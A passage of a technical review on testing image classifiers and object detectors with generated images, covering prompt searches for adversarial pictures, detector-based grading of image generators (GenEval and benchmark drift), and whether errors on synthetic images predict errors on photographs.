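| MambaVision | 77.9 | 14.5 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 95.9 | 7.8 |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 97.7 | 6.1 |

The two adversarially trained classifiers were the easiest to fool, which fits the finding in *NatADiff* that such training gives little protection against natural adversarial images. But both are old designs and might have been easy to fool without adversarial training too. The best rival method reached 83% on ResNet-50 and 49% on ConvNeXt. However, most earlier methods of this kind make only small changes to the pixels, so a method that can repaint the whole background ought to do better.

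Some prompt edits change which labels are correct. If the prompt adds a castle, "castle" is a reasonable label for the picture. Song and colleagues found that 0.9% to 6.5% of the prompts named another ImageNet class, and they did not count predictions of that class as errors. This rule doesn't cover classes that a prompt only implies. If an edit moves a dog to a beach, for example, the ImageNet class "seashore" would be a fair label for the picture.

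### Reusing prompts on other photographs

Song and colleagues also tested whether an edit found for one photograph works on others of the same class. They applied the successful prompts to 50 new photographs from each of 430 classes. Eleven classifiers misclassified an average of 42% to 44% of the edited photographs, depending on which classifier the search had targeted.

These rates include photographs that a classifier would have got wrong without any edit. ResNet-50 got 47% to 50% of the edited photographs wrong. The ResNet-50 that Wiles and colleagues used gets 24% of ordinary ImageNet photographs wrong, so if Song and colleagues' version is similar, about half of the errors may be unrelated to the edits.

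Prompts from a simpler search, without guidance or combinations, gave average error rates of 27% to 31%. This suggests that the full search finds more reusable prompts. But when a search found no prompt for a class, Song and colleagues counted all 50 photographs of that class as failed attacks, which lowers the simpler search's rate if it found fewer prompts. A better control would be to run the same photographs through FLUX.2 with a neutral instruction and count the errors.

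A search over words is also likely to miss causes that are hard to put into words. *UNBOX* (2026) describes a similar search for the visual cues a classifier uses. The search failed for howler monkeys, where the cues seem to be subtle textures and shapes in dense foliage. If invisible patterns cause some false alarms on generated stop signs, such a search might find prompts that lead to those false alarms without revealing the cause.

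### A score for detectors

The margin $J(p)$ assumes one label per picture, but a detector can return many boxes. The two scores below are an untested adaptation for detectors. Let $s_k$ be the confidence of the $k$-th box of the class in question, $\tau$ the confidence threshold, and $b^*$ a box that a person drew around the object. For missed objects, the search would maximise

$$J_{\text{miss}}(p)=\tau-\max_{k:\ \mathrm{IoU}(b_k,\,b^*)\ge 0.5}s_k$$

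and for false alarms, in pictures where people see no such object,

$$J_{\text{false}}(p)=\max_k s_k-\tau$$

If no box fits the object, the maximum in the first formula is zero. A positive score means an error in both cases.

The maximum confidence matters because the detector has found the object if one box that fits it passes the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, two boxes fit a horse with confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, and an edit lowers the first to 0.1. The average falls to 0.35, but the detector still reports the horse because the second box passes. The location of the box matters because the detector could miss the horse in front but detect a second horse in the background with a confidence of 0.9.

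If an edit moves or shrinks the horse, $b^*$ no longer fits, and $J_{\text{miss}}$ rises even if the detector draws a perfect box around the horse. The search would then favour edits that make the labels wrong. To prevent this, the program could keep the object's pixels fixed, or redraw the box after every edit and have people confirm the final boxes.

Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024), in *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, use a similar score for cars. They generate each scene with nine seeds and calculate

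$$\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t}\Big(1-\underset{j}{\mathrm{median}}\ \max_k\ p(\text{car}\mid x_j,b_k,\gamma_i)\Big)$$

Here $x_j$ is the picture made with seed $j$, $b_k$ is a predicted box, and $\gamma_i$ is one of $n_t$ IoU thresholds that the box has to meet. Taking the median over seeds keeps one odd picture from making a whole scene look difficult. But in a prompt search, making nine pictures per prompt would use up a 100-query limit after 11 prompts.

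Boreiko and colleagues applied the score to 1,200 scenes with two cars. At an IoU of 0.5, Faster R-CNN scored 11.2, RT-DETR 17.6 and a large YOLOv5 31.5 (lower is better), although the YOLOv5 has the highest AP of the three on COCO. The score has no confidence threshold, so a detector that finds every car but gives each a confidence of 0.7 would score 30. The YOLOv5's result may therefore partly reflect lower confidence rather than more missed cars.

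### Searches already run on detectors

The closest existing work, *MAGIC*, revises prompts until detectors report a stop sign, so it searches only for false alarms. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have searched for prompts that cause detectors to miss objects while using the object's location as part of the score.

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio et al., 2026) tests YOLOv8 on generated driving scenes using two search methods, neither of which changes the prompt. GIFTbench, an older method that the paper extends to detectors, applies a genetic algorithm to the generator's internal representation of the image. It needed an average of 232 evaluations per test image, while the paper's own method, which uses the detector's gradients, needed about six.

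Their loss averages over the detector's five most confident detections, because averaging over thousands of boxes would leave each one with almost no influence. By their measure, GIFTbench changed the class of 72% of these detections and the gradient method changed all of them. But the measure appears to compare detections by rank, so the 72% is not a rate of missed objects. If a car and a truck swap first and second place, both count as changed even though the detector still finds both.

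Language models can also suggest where a detector might fail. *GH-ESD* (2025) includes a prompt with separate questions about when a detector might miss an object, misclassify one or report one that isn't there. It also includes a second prompt for checking whether a particular box matches the suggested situation. The same questions could be used to generate the first image prompts for a search, with a different score for each kind of error.

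According to PulseAugur's *LLM-driven text prompts generate diverse edge-case images for AI training*, one pipeline generates edge cases for training by using a language model to turn captions into prompts for difficult images. The pipeline did better than standard augmentation and hand-written prompts on FishEye8K, an object detection benchmark. This is evidence that the images help with training, but the result doesn't measure how often a detector fails on them.

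### Success rates and failure rates

A search's success rate depends on how many attempts it gets. Zarei and colleagues found that 6.58% of their gradient-guided pictures caused a detection failure. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would produce at least one failure 99.9% of the time. For ResNet-50, Song and colleagues report that their search found a failure within 100 queries for 94% of photographs, so the two percentages aren't comparable.

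Choosing the prompt with the highest measured error rate also tends to overstate how often that prompt causes errors. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true error rate of 30%, and the program generates eight images from each. By chance alone, the highest measured rate among them will be about 61% on average. New images from the chosen prompt would have an error rate of about 30%.

The reuse test by Song and colleagues shows that edits found by search can be much less effective on new photographs. Edits found by searching against ConvNeXt succeeded on 87% of the original photographs. When the edits were reused on new photographs, ConvNeXt got only 35% wrong, including any it would have got wrong without the edits. The corresponding figures for Swin were 89% and 37%.

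*Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* describes a brute-force search over a car's type, colour, size, angle and background. On plain backgrounds, Faster R-CNN failed in 27% of pictures on average, but it failed in every picture of one group of small sports cars, which it usually labelled as airplanes. Such failures can depend on the exact angle. In one street scene, the detector FCOS labelled a purple coupé as a suitcase in all 16 pictures, but when the car was rotated by 10°, it labelled the car correctly in all 16.

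To estimate a failure rate in use, a tester would also need to know how often the conditions occur, and generators are a poor guide to this. Wiles and colleagues found a blue crayfish in 9% of their generated crayfish pictures, while only about one real crayfish in 10,000 is blue. A fairer test would fix the prompts at the end of the search, make new pictures from them, and compare the error rate with that of random prompts from the same template. The result would still apply only to those conditions, but it would not depend on how long the search ran.

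### Verifiers that accept bad pictures

A search tends to collect invalid pictures, which don't show the right object, because they easily make a model appear to fail. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of valid pictures and 10% of invalid ones. If half of the pictures that fool the model are invalid, 10% of the accepted pictures will be invalid too. If nine in ten are invalid, that share rises to half, even though the verifier is just as accurate. Invalid pictures may well become more common as a search moves towards strange prompts. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, cites a study in which pictures became less realistic as the prompts became more unusual.

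Song and colleagues' verifier has a further weakness, because the same small language model generates the edits and checks the results. If it wrongly accepts an edit that has turned a fox into something more like a wolf, the search stops and records a success. Their other checks on image quality are also automatic.

Zhu and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate how clearly the pictures showed the right animal. The average was 8.1 out of 10 with the CLIP term in the fitness score and 3.3 without it. A search with no validity check can therefore produce mostly bad pictures. The improvement is surprisingly large, given that the CLIP term can add at most 0.1 to a prompt's fitness, while one more misclassified picture out of eight adds 0.125.

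In the study by Weissl and colleagues, 20 people judged pictures from searches for errors in ImageNet classifiers. They considered the original label still correct for 79% of the pictures from the gradient method, but only 46% of those from GIFTbench. The GIFTbench figure is very uncertain because it comes from just four pictures, two of pizzas and two of teddy bears.

A detector can also act as the verifier. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) looked for photographs in which a vision-language model reports an object that isn't there. They accepted a photograph only if the open-vocabulary detector OWLv2 gave the object a confidence below 0.1. They chose a low threshold so that few photographs containing the object would pass, though it also rejected some that didn't contain it.

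This approach is less suitable when the model under test is also a detector. In a search for missed objects, the verifier would have to find the object that the tested detector missed, so it would reject every picture in which both detectors miss the object. The search would then overlook the weaknesses that detectors share, which are probably the most important.

People would therefore have to label the final pictures. They should also label pictures that the detector got right from the same prompts, without being told which are which. If the object is missing or unclear much more often in the pictures that the detector got wrong, the search has been finding the generator's mistakes as well as the detector's.

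## Detectors used to grade image generators

Researchers also run detectors on generated images to grade the generator. If the prompt is "two dogs", a program counts the dogs that the detector finds and passes the image only if the count is two. Any dog the detector misses counts against the generator. People who check the failed images find that some match the prompt exactly.

The main strength of this evidence is that it comes from tests of image generators, so nobody wrote the prompts to fool a detector. Many of the prompts are as plain as "a photo of a backpack". The generators are also much newer than those in the study by Sato and colleagues, where YOLOv5 missed most of the plain fire hydrants that DALL-E 2 generated.

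### How GenEval works

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) introduced one of the most widely used tests of this kind. It has 553 prompts, built from templates and COCO's 80 class names, and the generator makes four images for each prompt. Some prompts only name one or two objects. Others also specify a number, a colour, a relative position, or a different colour for each of two objects.

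The detector is Mask2Former, which was trained on COCO photographs and also traces each object's outline. The program first checks that Mask2Former detects every class named in the prompt with a confidence above 0.3. If the prompt specifies a number of objects, the threshold is 0.9, because the detector tends to draw too many low-confidence boxes when several similar objects appear together. The program compares positions by the centres of the boxes. To check a colour, it crops the object, replaces the background with grey and has CLIP choose among the colour names. An image passes only if it meets every requirement in the prompt.

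Ghosh and colleagues collected five human judgements on each of 1,200 images. GenEval's results matched human judgements 83% of the time, while two people agreed 88% of the time. On the 860 images where all five people agreed, GenEval's results matched their judgement 91% of the time.

These figures cover all six tasks together, so they don't show how often the detector misses an object. The single-object prompts are a better guide, because an image fails only if the detector doesn't report the object. On these prompts, Stable Diffusion 2.1's images passed 98% of the time and DeepFloyd IF's 97%. Even if every failed image contained its object, Mask2Former missed the object in only 2% to 3% of images, assuming that few of the passes were false alarms. This is an average over all of COCO's classes, so YOLOv5's trouble with hydrants is probably not typical of strong detectors on plain prompts.

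### Benchmark drift

An image can fail GenEval because of a mistake by the generator or by the detector. As generators make fewer mistakes, the detector's mistakes account for a larger share of the failures. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) calls the growing gap between a fixed test and human judgement "benchmark drift".

Eight generators made images from GenEval's prompts, and three people judged each image. The table shows the percentage of images that passed. The last two columns are calculated from those percentages, as explained below.

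| Generator | GenEval | People | Gap | Share of GenEval's failures that people pass, at least | Gap expected if GenEval always misjudged 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 | – | −2.3 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 | 7 | 2.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 | 18 | 7.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 | 24 | 8.1 |
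| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 | 27 | 6.9 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 | 42 | 11.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 59 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 | 72 | 12.9 |

The gap between GenEval's failure rate and people's averages about 12 points for the last four generators (Kamath and colleagues give 11.0 in their text). For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, GenEval fails 24.6% of the images and people fail 6.9%. People must therefore consider at least 72% of the images that GenEval fails to be correct (17.7 of the 24.6 points). The share is higher if GenEval also passes some images that people reject.

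Kamath and colleagues blame a change in the images, which have become less like the COCO photographs the detector was trained on. In one of their examples, Bagel correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus, but Mask2Former labelled the toothbrush a bird, with a confidence of 0.43. They suggest that the detector associates toothbrushes with bathrooms and birds with the sky.

However, the gap would also grow if the detector stayed exactly as good as before. Suppose that GenEval misjudges a share $e$ of correct images and the same share of incorrect ones, and that people pass a share $h$ of all images. The gap is then

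$$h-\big[h(1-e)+(1-h)e\big]=e\,(2h-1)$$

The gap is negative when people pass fewer than half of the images, because wrong passes then outnumber wrong failures. When people pass nearly all of them, almost every mistake is a wrong failure. The last column of the table uses $e=0.15$, close to the 17% disagreement that Ghosh and colleagues measured in 2023. These values follow most of the trend, so much of the drift may come from generators making fewer mistakes, without the detector getting worse.

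A constant error rate doesn't fully explain the gaps. Kamath and colleagues also tested longer, more detailed versions of the prompts, with which people passed 95% to 97% of the images from each of the last four generators. The formula predicts nearly equal gaps for these, but the gap was 15.7 points for FLUX.1-dev, 14.6 for Gemini, 9.0 for Bagel and 7.6 for Qwen-Image. GenEval therefore seems to be less accurate on some generators' images than on others'. FLUX.1-dev had the largest gap but is the oldest of the four, so images from newer generators are not always harder for the detector.

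The size of the gap in 2023 is also uncertain. Kamath and colleagues found that people gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 slightly lower scores than GenEval did, whereas Ghosh and colleagues had found that people scored it 7 points higher than GenEval, and DeepFloyd IF 11 points higher. The two teams asked people different questions, which may explain the disagreement.

These gaps are not the detector's miss rates, because GenEval can also fail a correct image for other reasons. The background can show through a hole in the object and cause CLIP to misclassify the colour, or the bounding boxes of a suitcase and the table above it can overlap too much. Kamath and colleagues do not separate these causes.

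Replacing the detector with a vision-language model doesn't necessarily prevent drift. Kamath and colleagues asked such models a single question about whether an image matched its prompt, and the answers agreed less with human judgments when the image generator was released after the vision-language model. Asking a separate question about each part of the prompt reduced the problem.

### A second look at the failures

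Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) give a breakdown by task in *EPIC*. Their system, also called EPIC, checks a generated image against its prompt, then edits it or makes a new one if something is wrong. They used it with FLUX.2-Klein-9B, a 2026 generator, and GenEval failed 227 of the final images. They then had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judge those 227 again. The paper does not report the image totals in the table, but its accuracy figures match four images per prompt.

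| Task | Images | Failed by GenEval | Judged correct by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 320 | 3 | 3 |
| Two objects | 396 | 16 | 16 |
| Number | 320 | 41 | 35 |
| Colour | 376 | 41 | 29 |
| Position | 400 | 36 | 32 |
| Two objects, two colours | 400 | 90 | 75 |
| Total | 2,212 | 227 | 190 |

GPT-5.5 judged 84% of the images that failed GenEval to be correct, including all 16 two-object failures and all three single-object failures. Those two tasks check only whether the objects are present, so if GPT-5.5 is right, the detector missed an object in all 19 images, including one generated from the prompt for a photo of a backpack.

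Mun and colleagues warn against reading the 84% as a miss rate. GPT-5.5 checked only the failures, so the audit cannot show how many of the 1,985 images that passed had something missing. If the passes in the two simplest tasks were all correct, Mask2Former missed an object in 19 of 716 images, or 2.7%. The rate would be about 1% with one object and 4% with two. Misses this rare can still cause nearly all of the failures in these tasks, because current generators hardly ever leave out an object.

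EPIC may have made the miss rate look lower than it would be on unselected images. EPIC checks images with another detector, SAM 3, so it may have replaced some in which the objects were hard to detect. But images made by the same generator without EPIC passed 100% of the time with one object and 96% with two, so misses can't have been much more common in those images.

The detector also missed objects in the other tasks. Mun and colleagues show 12 of the images that GenEval wrongly failed, seven of them because it did not find an object. The missed objects include a blue carrot, a toothbrush below a pizza and a yellow stop sign. The stop sign error is the opposite of the false alarms that worried Sato and colleagues, because the detector missed an oddly coloured sign that the judge accepted.

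The audit's weak point is its judge, GPT-5.5, because a model that tends to answer yes would produce much the same table. Mun and colleagues report no human check of these 227 verdicts. Including images with a missing object would have shown whether GPT-5.5 notices the absence. A person could also check the 19 simplest cases in a few minutes.

### Newer detectors

Researchers still use detectors to grade image generators. *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 generators can place one object to the left or right of another from the second object's perspective. To find the objects, they combined OWL-ViT, an open-vocabulary detector from 2022, with SAM 3.1, which outlines whatever matches a short phrase.

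In a comparison with human annotations for 120 pairs of prompts, OWL-ViT alone located 95.8% of the required objects. Adding SAM 3.1 raised this to 98.9%, removing about three quarters of the misses. The share with the right count rose from 89.6% to 97.1%. The final verdicts, which also depend on depth and the direction objects face, agreed with human judgments 87.1% of the time, up from 79.6%.

The 98.9% may be higher than it would be for ordinary prompts. Gu and colleagues kept only objects that are easy to recognise. For objects whose direction matters, they also required test images to pass an automatic check. They don't report how often the detectors located a named object that wasn't there.

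*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) uses RF-DETR to grade images generated from prompts with negations, such as "a non-red cup". It counts an object as present at a confidence threshold of 0.03, a tenth of GenEval's usual threshold. On 600 images labelled by people, the grader's agreement with the majority label was 72, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Individual annotators scored 66 when compared with the other two. However, Elfatairy and colleagues had tuned some of the grader's settings on 140 of the same images, so the grader's score may be slightly too high.

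People accepted 206 of the 600 images, and the newer grader wrongly failed 31 of those (15%). With the detailed prompts, GenEval wrongly failed at least 8% to 16% of the correct images from recent generators, so the newer grader is not clearly better by this measure, though its prompts are harder, with up to five objects. The errors again include misjudged colours and positions as well as missed objects.

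This grader failed 379 images, and 31 of those failures (8%) were wrong, compared with at least 72% for GenEval on Gemini's images. The share was low mainly because people rejected two thirds of the images, so most of the grader's failures were correct. If generators improved until people accepted 93% of the images, and the grader's error rates stayed the same, about 69% of its failures would be wrong. A newer detector will therefore not prevent benchmark drift unless it makes far fewer errors.

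In the full test of 211,200 images, objects that RF-DETR did not detect accounted for 12.6% of the failed requirements. Nobody has checked how many of those objects were in the images, so the figure combines the generators' omissions with the detector's misses.

Newer detectors therefore seem very good at finding a clearly drawn object when given its name. It is less certain that they avoid GenEval's particular mistakes, because no study appears to have run old and new detectors on the same current images. Running SAM 3.1 and RF-DETR on the 227 images from the EPIC audit would be an easy way to check. The images would also need human labels, because a detector that always reported the named object would appear to correct every miss.

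Even a perfect result would apply mainly to large, clearly visible objects, because these prompts usually make the named objects the subject of the picture. It would also apply only at the grader's threshold of 0.03. That would probably be too low for a car's detector, which can't ignore the classes that a prompt leaves out.

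## Whether errors on generated images predict errors on photographs

Most people who use a detector run it on photographs or video, so a failure on a generated image matters to them mainly if it also happens there. Detectors do make confident mistakes on unedited photographs, but it is less clear whether one that fails on a generated scene would also fail on a photograph of that scene. Tests on generated images seem to rank models fairly well under broad conditions such as night or snow, but there is little evidence that they predict how often a detector fails in use.

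### Photographs that fool a detector

In *Natural Adversarial Objects*, Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) made NAO, a counterpart to ImageNet-A for detectors. They ran a COCO-trained detector, EfficientDet-D7, on OpenImages, a set of about 1.9 million photographs with boxes for 600 classes. They kept a photograph if the detector made an error with a confidence above 0.8, either a box that matched no labelled object or a well-placed box with the wrong class. They ignored missed objects, which were too common in crowded scenes.

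This left 43,860 photographs. Five people checked each one and rejected it if the original label was wrong or if the object was blurred, partly hidden or only a depiction, such as a picture on a billboard. Only 7,934 (18%) passed. Most of the detector's apparent errors were therefore not clear errors, even though people had already labelled the photographs.

The errors that remained resemble the false alarms on generated stop signs. EfficientDet-D7 labelled a shark as an airplane, a coin as a clock and a moth as an umbrella. COCO has no class for sharks, coins or moths, just as it has none for street signs other than stop signs. A visible resemblance can evidently cause a false alarm even when the image is not generated.

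The table gives the AP of six detectors. The last column excludes detections of objects outside COCO's classes, such as the shark.

| Detector | COCO | NAO | NAO, ignoring objects outside COCO's classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 21.2 | 13.5 | 22.8 |
| Mask R-CNN | 37.9 | 15.2 | 24.6 |
| RetinaNet | 39.2 | 11.1 | 19.5 |
| EfficientDet-D2 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 25.4 |
| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
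| EfficientDet-D7 | 53.4 | 13.6 | 26.6 |

Lau and colleagues conclude that a better score on COCO does not necessarily mean a better score on NAO. But they chose the photographs in NAO because EfficientDet-D7 failed on them, so its score was bound to be low. D4, a smaller model from the same family, does slightly better on NAO.

NAO also shows a detector at its worst. If Lau and colleagues ran EfficientDet-D7 on all 1.9 million photographs, they kept only 0.4% of them. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) better shows how a detector performs on more ordinary photographs. An EfficientDet model scored 51.2 on COCO and 44 on a set drawn from OpenImages, a loss of 14%, compared with 75% for D7 on NAO. The true loss may be larger, because the set leaves out photographs with objects from classes the researchers dropped, and unfamiliar objects are a common cause of false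 alarms.

The same detector scored only 23.9 on ObjectNet_D, a set of photographs that paid workers took of everyday objects from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds. But each photograph has just one labelled object, so some correct detections of other objects probably count as false positives and lower the score.

### Bad weather, cartoons and tattoos

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) chose the pictures in *COCO-O* by subject, without looking at what a detector got wrong. They searched the web for combinations such as "cartoon + dog" and drew boxes for COCO's 80 classes. The set has 6,782 pictures in six groups: bad weather, paintings, handmade objects, cartoons, tattoos and sketches.

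Faster R-CNN's AP fell from 37.4 on COCO to an average of 16.4 on COCO-O, ranging from 25.1 in bad weather to 9.8 on sketches. The weather images are the most relevant to a car or a security camera, and on those Faster R-CNN lost about a third of its AP. Given the 37.4 on COCO, the baseline of 21.2 in the NAO comparison seems to come from an older version of Faster R-CNN. If so, its loss on NAO was about 64%, not 36%.

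Newer detectors do far better. The table adds scores from *SAM 3* (2025) and *DINOv3* (2025).

| Detector | COCO | COCO-O | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4 | 16.4 | −56 |
| DETR | 42.0 | 17.1 | −59 |
| Grounding DINO, small version | 45.7 | 35.3 | −23 |
| SAM 3 | 56.4 | 55.7 | −1 |
| EVA-02 with Co-DETR | 65.4 | 63.7 | −3 |
| DINOv3 with Plain-DETR | 65.6 | 66.4 | +1 |

Since a detector that does well on COCO tends to do well on COCO-O too, Mao and colleagues also calculate how far each detector $f$ lies above the usual trend. They call this effective robustness:

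$$\mathrm{ER}(f)=\mathrm{AP}_{\text{COCO-O}}(f)-0.45\,\mathrm{AP}_{\text{COCO}}(f)$$

The 0.45 comes from a line fitted to 11 older detectors. DETR scores −1.8, slightly worse than the trend, and the DINOv3 detector scores +36.8.

Mao and colleagues warn that large models may have seen similar pictures in training, so part of the gain may come from familiarity. The DINOv3 detector also uses a backbone with seven billion parameters, which would be hard to run in a car. Still, these scores limit what we can infer about current detectors from the older results on generated images. Most of those studies tested Faster R-CNN, DETR or early YOLO models, and a change of style alone cuts the AP of the first two by more than half. Some of the failures these models showed on generated pictures may have nothing to do with the object and may not occur with a newer detector.

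### How often the label is wrong

A test made of generated images can be informative about photographs only if its labels match what the images show and the images resemble those the detector will be used on, at least in the ways that affect detection. The test should also rank detectors in roughly the same order as a test on photographs would.

The best measurements of label validity come from tests of classifiers. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) is the original study of GIFTbench, the genetic search that Weissl and colleagues later tried on YOLOv8. Each search started from an image the classifier classified correctly and stopped at the first one it misclassified. Two of the 364 participants then judged each image.

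These results are for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the larger of two step sizes. A picture counts as recognisable only if both people thought it showed something that belongs in the dataset, such as a digit or a real-world object.

| Prompted content | Pictures the classifier got wrong | Recognisable | Still the prompted class | Usable share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 87 | 35 | 12 | 14 |
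| House numbers (SVHN) | 95 | 22 | 4 | 4 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 87 | 54 | 37 | 43 |
| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 87 | 82 | 46 | 53 |
| Pizzas (ImageNet) | 73 | 73 | 63 | 86 |

A generated picture can look good without clearly showing the intended object. People recognised an object in 94% of the teddy bear pictures, but only 53% were still recognisable as teddy bears. The classifier may have been right to label many of the others differently.

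These rates are probably worse than they would be with ordinary prompting, because the search was designed to find errors and used a guidance scale of only 1.4, which gives the prompt little influence on the image.

A later study suggests that testers can trade variety for validity. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, used StyleGAN2, which is a GAN, and moved each picture's internal code $w$ towards the average code $\bar w$:

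$$w'=\bar w+\psi\,(w-\bar w)$$

With $\psi=1$ nothing changes, and smaller values give more typical pictures. For handwritten digits, two assessors accepted 11 of 25 pictures (44%) at $\psi=1$ and 20 of 25 (80%) at $\psi=0.6$. The 95% Wilson intervals, 27% to 63% and 61% to 91%, overlap slightly. The accepted pictures also became more alike, which is a drawback if the aim is to find unusual conditions. Merabishvili and colleagues suggest that the guidance scale could play the same role in diffusion models, but they did not test this.

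Neither study involved bounding boxes. Testing a detector also requires the object's location, so the share of usable images could be even lower.

### Looking real is not enough

People cannot reliably judge by eye whether a generated image is good enough for a detector. In *Diffusion-Based Synthetic Brightfield Microscopy Images for Enhanced Single Cell Detection* (2025), experts could tell generated images of cells from real ones only about half the time, no better than guessing. Yet as generated images replaced more of the real training data, the detectors' scores fell slightly at strict IoU thresholds, which suggests that their boxes fitted the cells less closely.

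*Beyond Pixel Similarity* (2026) proposes a more direct check for sonar images, in which detectors are trained on real images and tested on generated ones. A high score suggests the generator has kept the features detectors use. But this check can't validate a test meant to find failures, because a low score could mean either that the images are unrealistic or that they realistically show something the detector can't recognise.

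Resemblance is easier to establish when the tester changes only one thing. In *Making the Discrete Continuous*, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) used a physical model of the camera sensor, not a diffusion model, to darken photographs of people. They compared 500 darkened examples with 500 real ones of similar brightness and size, three times, with different people each time. The detector's scores on the two kinds matched on most measures but differed at an IoU of 0.8, possibly because annotators had drawn less accurate boxes on the real dark photographs.

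The darkened pictures then revealed a weakness that had not shown up on the real test set. On real photographs, the detector seemed to do about equally well at every brightness, but fewer than 100 of the 9,650 people in the set appeared very dark in the image (under 100 electrons per pixel on the sensor). When Pais and colleagues darkened 500 bright examples step by step, AP fell from about 30 at 1,000 electrons to 10 or less at 10 electrons, and below 3.5 electrons the detector found nobody.

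This is a good example of what artificial test images can do, but the failure occurred when the camera's gain was not raised to compensate for the dark, and Pais and colleagues do not report whether people could still see the pedestrian. A diffusion model prompted for "night" would change far more than the brightness, so the close match is little evidence that errors on its images would predict errors on photographs.

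### Ranking models

*Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) argues that a synthetic benchmark must at least put models in the right order, even if the scores themselves are off. A common measure is Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s rank on real images and its rank on generated ones, then for $n$ models without ties

$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

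Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if detectors rank the same on generated images as on photographs, and −1 if the order is reversed. If the best two of four detectors swap places, the correlation is 0.8. If the best two of 40 swap places, it is 0.9998, although someone who used the generated images to choose a detector would choose the second best.

Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) made the most thorough comparison in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*. They tested 40 segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. All 40 were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken mostly in good conditions. The researchers used Stable Diffusion to generate new scenes from Cityscapes label maps, which mark the road, cars and people, with prompts such as "in snow" or "in night". They then compared each model's score on these images with its score on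 real photographs taken in the same condition.

The table shows the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores, which measures how closely they follow a straight line.

| Source of the test images | Night | Rain | Snow | Fog | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| GAN trained on photographs of the condition | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 | – | – |
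| Physical fog simulator | – | – | – | 0.82 | – |

The correlations are high, but a tester could also use the ordinary Cityscapes photographs to predict how models will rank in bad weather. For fog, the correlation with those photographs was 0.78, so the images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 did not improve the prediction. For night, the correlation with ordinary photographs was less than half that with generated images. Generated images therefore helped most in the conditions least like those in the available photographs.

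General similarity to photographs does not explain this. The GAN's night pictures predicted the models' scores at night much better than the ordinary Cityscapes photographs did, even though they were further from real night photographs by FID (254 against 237, where lower is closer). Presumably the GAN reproduced the darkness and headlights well, and its errors were in features that did not matter for the scores.

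These results are encouraging for testing detectors, but they don't transfer directly. The label maps came from real streets, so the generator had a layout to follow and the labels were more reliable than those from a prompt alone. The 40 models also ranged from a small network for mobile phones to large transformers, and ranking models that differ so much is easier than choosing between two good ones. Finally, the correlation would still be 1 if every model scored exactly 20 points lower on generated images than on photographs, so a high correlation doesn't mean that the scores are right.

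Loiseau and colleagues also painted unusual objects, such as elephants and bathtubs, into Cityscapes photographs and measured how well each model flagged them as unfamiliar. Correlations with results on real objects were around 0.8 for the 656 pictures that people had selected for realism, and somewhat lower for all 23,040. The obstacle study by Mütze and colleagues, which tested actual detectors, found similar but less reliable agreement. Its four open-vocabulary detectors ranked in the same order on real and generated objects with four of the five prompts, allowing for a tie, but with the fifth, OmDet-Turbo went from last to roughly joint first.

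*Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) points to one reason detectors might rank differently on synthetic images than on real ones. In its five pairs of real and synthetic drone scenes, the mix of classes, the number of objects and their sizes all differed. A detector that is good with small objects would lose its advantage if the synthetic objects were larger.

### Training on generated images

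If generated images contain what a detector needs to recognise objects in photographs, training on them should improve results on photographs. It often does when photographs are scarce. In *ODGEN* (2024), researchers added generated images to a training set of 200 photographs. Detection improved as they added more, but hardly changed between 5,000 and 10,000 generated images. *Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?* (2026) notes that extra generated images may help in crowded scenes with small, partly hidden objects and make almost no difference in simpler ones.

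Generated images are a poor substitute for photographs. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) review the research in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* and report that detectors trained on synthetic images, which for them include computer graphics and composites as well as generated images, often do much worse on photographs. They doubt that anyone can close this gap completely, because some variation in real scenes can't be anticipated.

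Adding even a few photographs to a training set of synthetic images often helps a lot, and nobody is sure why. Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest that a detector may learn to rely on artefacts of the synthetic images, and that a few photographs correct this. If they are right, generated images contain cues that photographs lack. A detector trained only on photographs might also react to those cues when tested on generated images, and make errors it would not make on photographs.

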